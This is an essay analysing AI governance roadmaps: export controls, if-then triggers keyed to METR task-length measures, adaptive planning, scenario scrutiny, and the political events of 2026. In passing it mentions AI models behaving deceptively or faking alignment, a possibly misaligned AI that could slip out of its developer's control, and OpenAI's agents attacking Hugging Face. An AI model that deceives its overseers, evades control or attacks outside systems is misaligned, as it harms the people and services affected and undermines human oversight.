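CAISI, the testing body in the American plan, has already published evaluations of several Chinese models. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year, and has previously recommended 184 staff. A larger CAISI would be useful whether the government wanted to win a race or decide when to pause. But the White House also asked it to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. American buyers may find those tests useful, but the tests make Beijing less likely to accept CAISI as a neutral judge. China's governance plan suggests platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, which might be easier to agree on than a single judge.

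People who want coordination disagree about transparency. Plan A would have companies publish all their AI research, while the MIRI draft would ban research on better algorithms. IFP proposes that companies publish measures of how far AI has automated their research but keep some breakthroughs private. That compromise works for a country that wants to lead, and it would also show other governments that development was speeding up.

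The American and Chinese plans both encourage developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This conflicts with a halt, because no later treaty could recall the copies. MIRI's researchers also expect very capable open models to make large-scale misuse much more likely.

Data centres would also be politically hard to shut down, because owners who had spent billions on them would resist. A shared ceiling conflicts less with construction, because companies could keep using the sites under inspection. Governments could reduce the conflict now by requiring new sites to leave room for monitoring equipment. It is uncertain how quickly data centres can be built, because local opposition is strong. IFP reports that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres, and that a supermajority of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed having an AI data centre in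 their area.

### Does a larger lead buy time?

Export controls are the hardest case because IFP recommends them partly for the sake of coordination. Recommendations 15 to 21 would extend the American lead through measures on chipmaking equipment, chip sales, copying of American models, the registry, the security of model weights, electricity and data centres. Recommendations 22 and 23 prepare for cooperation. The first would use the US–China dialogue to develop guidelines for rapid AI progress and discuss verification tools, and the second would bring in other countries that have national AI institutes. A US–China deal would have to account for third countries because both American and Chinese companies use compute there.

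By IFP's estimate, controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. Its advantage in the compute that companies can actually use is only about tenfold. IFP attributes the difference to four gaps:

- Washington has approved some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in others.
- Foundries such as TSMC may make chips for Chinese front companies.
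- Chinese developers rent advanced chips abroad through cloud services.

The tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about eight months in model capability. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. An American industry estimate suggests that stopping distillation, the Chinese practice of training on American models' outputs, would add about seven more. In IFP's best case, which requires nearly everything to work, the lead could exceed two years. That is consistent with its other figures. If each tenfold advantage adds eight months, a hundredfold advantage plus an end to distillation gives 8 + 8 + 7 = 23 months.

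If only American developers slowed to half speed, their present lead would last 16 months, and a two-year lead would last four years. Verification tools probably need two to five years, so the present lead would run out before they were ready, but a two-year lead would cover much of that time. This is a good argument for extending the lead.

It depends, however, on American companies using the time to be careful. A lead over China does not give one American company a lead over another. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, and that competitor could be American. Without domestic rules or an agreement among the companies, they could spend the whole two years racing each other.

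### Does a larger lead buy a deal?

IFP expects a larger US lead over China to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. The opposing view is that China would refuse limits while it was behind, or race harder to catch up. MIRI's researchers argue that racing leaves developers less time for alignment and makes them more likely to miss signs of danger. They also think a rival that feared losing decisively might turn to sabotage or war.

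Which of these is right depends largely on the deal's terms. The further behind China was, the more it would gain from a deal that promised both countries equal capability, and the more the United States would have to give up. If the deal instead froze the gap, a larger American lead would make it less valuable to China and reduce the sacrifice required of the United States. A lead is therefore useful for bargaining only if American leaders are willing to give some of it up. IFP hopes a larger lead will let the United States keep its long-term leadership while managing the risks, but Washington cannot keep the whole lead if it trades some of it for China's cooperation.

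IFP wants Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which could add to this difficulty by writing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law. The act would stop a president from selling those chips for a small trade concession, but it could also stop a negotiator from offering them in return for inspections. A clause that allowed sales to jointly monitored sites would keep that option open.

China objects to technology barriers in its plans, and its AI+ policy supports domestic chips, so Chinese leaders probably dislike the controls and want to escape them. That doesn't show that they would refuse a deal because of the controls, and a country of China's size might well want its own chip industry even without them.

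If Washington wants to keep open the options of leading and coordinating, it makes sense to restrict chip sales first and relax the rules later in exchange for inspections. The reverse order is harder to correct, because China would keep the chips it had bought and inspectors would have to find them. But restrictions take time to widen the US lead, since the chips already in China keep working, so restrictions adopted a few months before a crisis would help little.

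Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. The US–China dialogue in 2026 does not settle it, because it followed both strict controls and approved sales of powerful chips. A more informative test would be whether Chinese officials became more or less cooperative after a specific rule change, particularly if analysts on both sides had written down their predictions first. If Chinese spending on chip factories rose just as fast after Washington loosened its controls as after it tightened them, the controls are probably not driving the race. In the United States, researchers could check whether companies moved compute into safety work as the country's lead grew.

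The most direct test would be for Washington to offer to sell China a limited number of chips for one data centre, on condition that inspectors from both countries monitored it. If China accepted, the export controls would have secured something useful for a treaty. A single refusal would show much less, because Chinese negotiators might be holding out for better terms.

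## Can a plan with decision points replace a fixed chain?

A government that keeps open the options of leading and coordinating will eventually have to choose between them, and it helps to know in advance what evidence should settle the choice. Water engineers face a similar problem because a flood barrier can take decades to plan and build, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Some now write plans with several possible routes and agreed conditions for switching between them.

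### How adaptive pathways work

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier planning methods. Planners first define success in measurable terms. They then estimate the conditions under which each measure, including the current one, would no longer achieve it. The date when those conditions arrive is the measure's "sell-by date". This date depends on the scenario, since a low dike becomes inadequate sooner if the sea rises quickly. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years with a range from 40 to 60.

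The planners draw the results like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends where the measure stops working, and transfer stations show which other measures could take over. All the routes meet the same minimum standard, but they differ in cost and side effects. To know when to change lines, planners track signposts, such as sea level or the area of farmland, and set a trigger value for each.

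Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the freshwater supply from the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. They expected existing policy to last about 30 years and small improvements to add another ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres in spring would work beyond 2100, but nobody would need to store that much water before about 2080. Their plan therefore starts with more efficient water use and adds planning rules that keep new buildings from blocking a higher lake later.

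The case was illustrative and relied partly on expert judgement, and its dates were sensitive to the target. Newer model results suggested that existing policy would last about 50 years if the Netherlands accepted a water shortage once every ten years. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes prefer vague targets, which make it hard to tell when a measure has expired.

Like backcasting, this method starts from a desired outcome, but planners do not commit to a single route or to fixed dates for the later steps.

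London has used a flood plan with decision points since 2012. The plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). Officials check a set of indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full update moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time to have the chosen option working by 2070.

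The update also corrected the time allowed for planning the upgrades downstream of the Barrier, from five years to between 10 and 15. Since those upgrades are still due by 2040, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035.

### Three measures for AI

A simple AI version could start with companies' own safety frameworks, then move to mandatory outside audits, and then to an international limit verified by inspectors. Dutch planners can miss a target in a dry summer and learn from it, but if the goal is that no AI system causes thousands of deaths, a single miss would be a catastrophe. AI planners would therefore need signs that a measure is weakening well before it fails.

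| Measure | When it stops being enough | Possible signpost | Preparation for the next measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Companies loosen their own rules, or a leading developer has none | Changes to published frameworks | Train auditors and pass a law that gives them access |
| Mandatory audits | A developer beyond the law's reach gets close to a dangerous capability | The gap between domestic and foreign models | Count chips and test monitors jointly with other countries |
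| Verified international limit | A dangerous model needs so little compute that inspectors cannot find the cluster | The compute needed for a fixed level of capability | Develop safeguards that work without a limit on compute |

Company frameworks may already have expired under the test in the first row. Six of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not published one by December 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Neither event triggered mandatory audits, because nobody had agreed in advance that it should.

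AI researchers have proposed this kind of planning, but no published study seems to have carried it out in full. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios by computer, looking for policies that do well in almost all of them, and using adaptive pathways to handle later changes. *Rebooting AI Governance* also argues for planning methods designed for deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations (2025) comes closer, with five scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI capabilities to a rapid takeoff, and a set of decision points for policymakers. A full study would also have to estimate when each measure expires in each scenario, which would be hard because no model of AI progress is as reliable as a model of a river.

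### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers in AI policy are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a specific dangerous capability, it will have specific protections in place or delay the model until it does. The stage gates inside AI companies follow this pattern, but a regulator could impose the same rule.

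Karnofsky's main example is a model that could expertly advise someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. He calls this capability a tripwire. To make it testable, he suggests asking whether the model's help would give a malicious, college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months a more than 10 per cent chance of success. A developer whose model had crossed the tripwire could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

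Evaluators can't run the full experiment, since it would mean making a weapon, so they use easier tests, such as questions about laboratory work. A model that does badly on these tests probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that does well may or may not have it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the protections mandatory when tests show that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

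People who disagree about timelines can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the rule to require strong protections soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects the rule to require little more than testing. Developers can also work back from the tripwire to decide when to start hiring security staff. This makes the commitment a short backward chain whose date depends on when a model reaches the tripwire.

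In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks regulation and probably international coordination will be necessary. He also considers the method a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. In the meantime, he would let companies include an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to overtake them. That is understandable, but if every developer has such a clause, one careless company could release all the others from their promises.

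### Pacing as a trigger

IFP uses the same if-then structure to define "pacing" more precisely. Under its definition, governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer, including defences for the rest of society.

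Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. A company would not have to leave its chips idle, so pacing should be easier to accept than a halt. But IFP does not say where the thresholds should be, or how large the incentives must be to outweigh the advantage of a faster research programme. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, most of the freed compute went to other models. Unless the rules specify where resources must go, a company could comply by moving the same kind of research to a model just below the threshold.

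IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to choose a response if AI capabilities keep growing exponentially. If a plan uses a trigger, that time depends on how far below the danger point the trigger is set.

### Where the trigger has to sit

METR's measure of AI progress could serve as a signpost. It tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A "seven-hour task" is therefore about a day's work for a human, however quickly the AI finishes it.

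Suppose that AI becomes dangerous without outside audits once it can complete 160-hour tasks, or four weeks of human work, and that audits take 18 months to set up. Both numbers are invented, and nobody knows where the real danger point is. The trigger has to come 18 months before the danger:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

IFP reports that task length doubles roughly every seven months. More recent readings from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four. The table gives the trigger level at both rates, with a shorter and a longer lead time for comparison:

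| Lead time of the measure | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 36 months | 19 minutes | 4.5 hours |

For the audits, which take 18 months to set up, a planner who expects fast progress would set the trigger at tasks of about seven hours. METR estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so AI had passed the trigger by then. If a government had started setting up audits that February, they would have been ready in August 2027. At the fast rate, AI would reach 160-hour tasks around May 2027, three months before the audits were ready.

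A planner who expects slower progress would set the trigger at about 27 hours, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the spring of 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. After that, AI might have passed 27 hours without anyone being able to confirm it.

The planner could lower the trigger to 16 hours, the highest level that METR can measure reliably. If task length doubled every seven months, this would give 23 months of warning, five more than the audits require. If it doubled every four months, the warning would be only 13 months. The planner therefore still has to forecast the rate of progress to set a trigger, but no longer has to predict the date when the danger will arrive.

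How often a government checks its indicators also matters. At the fast rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, so a government that checked once a year would have to lower its trigger from seven hours to less than one. In the five years between reviews of the Thames indicators, task length would grow more than 30,000-fold. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

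They also propose reassessing a plan when AI completes software projects of several weeks without help, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. These triggers are clear enough to be useful, but the first would come late in the example here. At two weeks of work, or 80 hours, only one doubling remains before the danger point, which takes four to seven months. That is enough time to reconsider a plan or use a measure that is ready, but not to set up audits from scratch.

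### The case for triggers and the case against

Triggers are useful mainly because an agency can keep the same rule when forecasts change, whereas it would have to rewrite a fixed schedule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, partly because regulators start with little information. Triggers can also spare people from restrictions against a danger that never comes.

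An adaptive plan needs an indicator that people can observe, and AI companies control much of the relevant data. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant indicator of sudden capability gains, but they expect individual companies to be reluctant to publish it. A trigger could make this worse, because a company that must accept audits at seven hours has a reason not to look hard for a way to reach eight. Evaluators would therefore need access to the best internal models and enough time to find out what they can do. Public records of AI incidents, such as the OECD's monitor, avoid this problem but usually record harm only after it has happened.

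In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present that monitor as a way to detect weak signals of future threats, an approach that works best for dangers that start small.

The change also has to be slow enough to allow a response. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that an AI system's behaviour can change abruptly and that the effects can spread quickly to connected systems. If a new training method took AI from five-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks in one step, a seven-hour trigger would give only about three to five months of warning, even if evaluators noticed the jump immediately.

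Finally, somebody has to act on the signal. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of tipping events, stresses that a skilful warning is useful only to a decision-maker who can respond to it. The Environment Agency owns 12 per cent of the flood defences on the Thames, so most of the work depends on other owners. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* compares the European Union's rules to an immune system that can detect a threat but not respond to it.

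*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to be aligned. Developers did not pause, which shows how easily people get used to a warning sign if they have not agreed beforehand how to respond to it. However, nobody actually made those commitments in 2020, and a careful drafter might have required more than one deceptive answer in a test.

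An international trigger might also lead countries to race to the brink and hope they could stop there. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* raises this objection, though it supports a conditional treaty. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes the problem worse, because each government can tell itself that the brink is further away. *From trends to optimized forecasts* cites evidence that greater uncertainty about a threshold is likely to reduce cooperation. Negotiators might therefore do better with a clear but somewhat arbitrary line, set well below the likely danger point.

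A fixed chain is better at showing long lead times. Planners who work back from a verified limit soon learn that engineers need years to build and test the monitors, which they might otherwise discover only when a warning signal arrives. But a fixed chain includes no fallback if a step fails. When the European standards bodies missed their deadline in April 2025, the AI Act's timetable had no alternative for companies, and legislators eventually moved the dates.

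### What to start now and what to leave to a trigger

The two methods work well together if planners start the slow work now and leave the rest to triggers. In the example, AI reached tasks of at least 16 hours in March 2026. It would then reach the invented danger point by about April 2027 at the fast rate, or February 2028 at the slow one. That is roughly five to 15 months after the end of November 2026, so planners can't wait for a trigger before starting a measure that takes longer.

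| Measure | When to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors for data centres | Now | They probably need two to five years of serious work |
| A chip registry | Now | It gets harder to trace chips after their owners resell them |
| Audit staff and legal powers | Now | In the example, they take 18 months |
| The duty to pass an audit | At a trigger | Auditors can begin quickly once they have staff and powers |
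| Moving compute out of risky research | At a trigger | A company can do it within days or weeks |
| A limit on training | At a trigger, with a deal and monitors already in place | It is expensive, and may prove unnecessary |

IFP's report largely follows this division, with 23 preparatory measures for the near term and pacing only if AI R&D crosses a threshold. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described in January, experts and two members of Congress also discussed both which warning signs to watch for and which "no-regrets" actions the government could take in the meantime.

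A government that prepares early could end up paying for auditors who have little to do. It could also prepare and then hesitate when the signal came. To make hesitation harder, legislators could pass the audit law now and have the duty begin automatically when an independent body confirms that AI has passed the trigger, unless they vote to stop it. They would still have to decide what happens when the body cannot get a reliable reading. If the duty could not begin without one, the law would have failed at 16 hours. If an unreliable reading were enough to start the duty, AI companies would have a strong incentive to help pay for better tests.

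## Where do the chains have missing steps?

A law that takes effect automatically at a trigger still needs legislators who are willing to pass it, and few roadmaps explain what would make them willing. Such a gap is easy to overlook in a plan with precise thresholds and dates. Five questions, asked of each step, will find most gaps:

1. Is the step necessary, or could another route replace it?
2. Are the steps together sufficient to reach the goal?
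3. Who performs the step? The answer should be a body with the legal power and the staff to do it. "Governments" is too vague.
4. What makes them do it? A step that goes against the performer's interests needs a special reason.
5. What happens if the step fails or comes late? The plan may have a fallback, or it may simply end there.

A chip registry does fairly well on these questions. Inspectors need one, America's export control agency could compile it, and Congress could order the agency to do so. Even an incomplete registry would narrow the search for missing chips. "Washington and Beijing agree to a halt" does much worse. The step makes clear who has to act, but neither government wants to, and the plan offers little if they refuse. The halt proposals also do badly on the second question, since they never define the result that would let development resume.

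### Writing the story in which the plan works

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a more demanding test. Whoever makes a proposal writes a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next. They also ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others do. This question is meant to catch plans that work only if somebody ignores their incentives.

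The post gives six examples of what the exercise can expose:

| Weakness | Proposal | Where the story breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal to good values | Develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) democratically, through many nations | The proposer may have no picture of how this would work |
| Bad analogy | Retrain displaced workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AGI can also do the jobs that they would move into |
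| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | China starts a crash programme, and the winner has no plan for its year in the lead |
| Optimistic assumption | Sign an international safety agreement | Countries that would otherwise be racing look for ways to break out |
| Inconsistency | Pause before AI becomes a superhuman coder | Much of the verification technology does not exist yet |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI developers liable for harm | Liability does not help a company that must choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead |

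The group drafting what became Plan A found an inconsistency in its own story. It wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification tools. It therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. The discovery also changed the group's policy priorities.

The liability example uses characters from *AI 2027*. An American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and give up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some earlier public releases, but it doesn't resolve this choice. Supporters could reply that liability is meant for other dangers, such as misuse, or that it is one modest part of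 a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It tests a modest measure by finding a story in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how contrived its events had to be.

A proposal that fails this test has a serious problem, but one that passes has met only a minimum standard, because the writer can invent whatever the plan lacks. If the plan needs monitors, the writer can add a crash programme to the previous chapter. In reality, somebody has to pay for the programme and find the engineers, in a field with perhaps 50 people. The writer can also invent political cooperation. Semafor wrote that Plan A "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed.

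A reader of the October post similarly objected that every scenario assumes someone has the authority to pause, verify or enforce, and that the story tests nothing if nobody does. Another reader thought the equilibrium question was useless for leaders who act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied that a plan may depend on a leader acting against their incentives, but its author must then argue that the leader probably will. That standard is reasonable, and it leads back to the fourth question on the list.

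Writing in detail can also make an author overconfident, since people tend to judge events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. One remedy is a tabletop exercise like the group's, in which each participant pursues the interests of one government or company, so no single author can make everyone cooperate. Another is to write competing scenarios. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to the scenario, invites others to write scenarios for an indefinite halt, for starting with American regulation, and for plans that are less desirable than Plan A but easier to implement. *Plan A* also says the team knows much more about AI than about its politics.

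### What long chains do to the odds

Even if every step is plausible, the whole plan may not be. If six steps each have an 80 per cent chance of success and are independent, the chance that all six succeed is:

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

For an even chance of completing the chain, each step would need a chance of about 89 per cent.

Steps in a political plan are rarely independent. Suppose that public alarm about AI is equally likely to be high or low, and that each step has a 95 per cent chance of success when alarm is high and 65 per cent when it is low. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance that all six succeed rises to about 41 per cent because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

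A shared cause can also help one step and hurt another. A sudden crisis might persuade two governments to sign a treaty but leave engineers no time to finish the monitors. With six steps at 80 per cent each, the chance of completing the chain could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how the steps are related. Planners can account for this by estimating each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplying the estimates. Critics need to do the same, because someone who splits one 80 per cent step into three and gives each part 80 per cent lowers the estimate for that step to 51 per cent without having learned anything.

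Alternative routes improve the odds. The table again treats the steps as independent:

| Six-step chain | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Every step has an 80% chance | 26% |
| One step also has a backup that works half the time | 29% |
| Every step has such a backup | 53% |
| The first step has a 20% chance and the others 80% | 7% |
| The first step has a 20% chance and the others are certain | 20% |

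If every later step depends on the first, improving the later steps cannot make the plan more likely to succeed than its first step is. Plan A puts its chance of happening at 3 to 15 per cent, so better engineering would help mainly if it also made leaders more willing to sign.

### What was supposed to make leaders act

AI roadmaps most often leave out what would cause the first political step. Those that name a cause usually cite a crisis, an election or pressure from inside the companies. All three occurred in the second half of 2026, which provides an early test of whether they lead to that step.

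In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, to which IFP's report responded. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These events came so close together that it is hard to be confident which of them caused what followed.

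OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security are still not good enough by then. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work, but not for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability.

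The effect would depend on how often developers finish such models. If a company finished one every 120 days and all work on its successor had to wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Neither the delay nor the waiting period supports the first step of a halt. According to Mynavi News, Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both hard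 to achieve and undesirable.

The American government has mostly relied on promises. In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary and relies on measures such as internal and external audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A White House body, the SI Force, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but that alone will not show whether the auditor can stop anything.

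### The election and the bills

In November's midterm elections, the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Voters who were angry about a nearby data centre could have given that answer without worrying about superintelligence. More relevant is a September poll cited by AP, in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI has developed too fast.

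By early December, there were three serious bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI R&D. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

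The Democrats cannot pass these bills alone if opponents filibuster, because most bills would then need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four from Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. SAFE has one Republican backer. Legislators also disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

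A halt has less support. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that his bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. A new group called Irreplaceable is spending at least a million dollars on a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

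Congress may act sooner on chips, for a reason that isn't in the roadmaps. In November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to allegations that one of the company's customers had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties responded by pushing for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Stricter controls could help with chip tracking, but they give Congress no reason to limit American AI.

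### What the United States and China agreed

In September, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

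Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency, which reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on what AI systems can do or a way to verify one.

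On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Disputes over chips also remain. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

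| Link in the chain | Evidence by 4 December 2026 | Does 2026 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An incident alarms people with power | Company pauses, and new bills in Congress | Yes, though other causes contributed |
| Alarmed companies slow down | Delays that each company sets and ends itself | Partly |
| An election favours people who want rules | Democratic majorities in both chambers | Partly |
| Congress passes binding limits | Three bills, no agreed text and a reluctant president | Not yet |
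| Washington and Beijing start to talk | A dialogue and an incident channel | Yes |
| They accept limits on AI capability | Nothing public beyond the military principle | Not yet, and Trump rejects global regulation |

Alarm has so far led to talks and voluntary audits, the steps that were easiest for leaders to take. A worse incident might change that, and five months is a short time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. But a roadmap that relies on a crisis to make governments act now needs a reason why the next crisis would produce binding limits when this one did not.

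### What experts want and what they expect

Planners could test their political steps by asking people separately whether a measure is desirable and whether it is likely. Ojanen and colleagues did this in their survey of European experts, using a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that maps disagreement instead of pushing a panel towards consensus. They invited 203 specialists, of whom 22 answered the first round in April and May 2024 and 19 the second. Twelve answered both. In the first round, participants rated statements about the future for probability and desirability, each on a five-point scale, and explained their answers.

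Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts considered some of the measures they most wanted, including global coordination and citizen participation, among the least probable, but the figures for global coordination are less pessimistic. Most of the experts (86 per cent) thought it desirable for strong treaties or international bodies to govern AI by the end of the decade. Some 37 per cent thought this unlikely, 28 per cent thought it likely and 36 per cent were in the middle. About 22 people answered, so the gap between "unlikely" and "likely" is roughly two people.

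The experts were more doubtful about severe safety restrictions on larger and more capable models. About 46 per cent thought these unlikely within a few years, but only 48 per cent wanted them, so the least likely measure was not always the most popular. A larger share, 81 per cent, expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

The survey took place two years before the events of 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to what Congress or the Chinese government will do now. But its method would suit roadmap writers. If workshop participants rate a treaty as highly desirable but fairly unlikely, they should then ask what would have to change to make it more likely. The answer is often the step missing from the roadmap.

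### Evidence that nobody acts on

Plans that rely on monitoring have another possible gap near the end of the chain. A monitor can show that a data centre used 5 per cent more electricity than its declared work required, but an official still has to decide what that means. The explanation could be a faulty meter, an inefficient cooling system or a secret training run. An official who has spent years defending the agreement has a reason to prefer the first two, while an opponent has a reason to prefer the third. Both biases were also possible in interpreting the disputed seismic readings of the 1970s.

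Officials' failure to act on findings can undo much of the benefit of better monitoring. In the earlier sampling example, inspectors had an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one forbidden unit. If officials act on only half of such findings, the chance that cheating leads to a response falls to about 43 per cent, and doubling the number of inspections could not raise it above 50 per cent.

The problem may get worse as AI improves, because the evidence could become more ambiguous and so easier to explain away. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

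The threat of losing its data centres may deter a government from cheating, but it may also make the other government reluctant to call a suspicious reading a violation, because it could lose its own data centres in the response. A treaty could reduce this reluctance with smaller penalties that begin automatically, such as suspending work at the site until the operator explains the reading. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works this way. A government would find such a rule harder to accept than a company would, because each false alarm from a rival's inspectors could shut down a valuable site.
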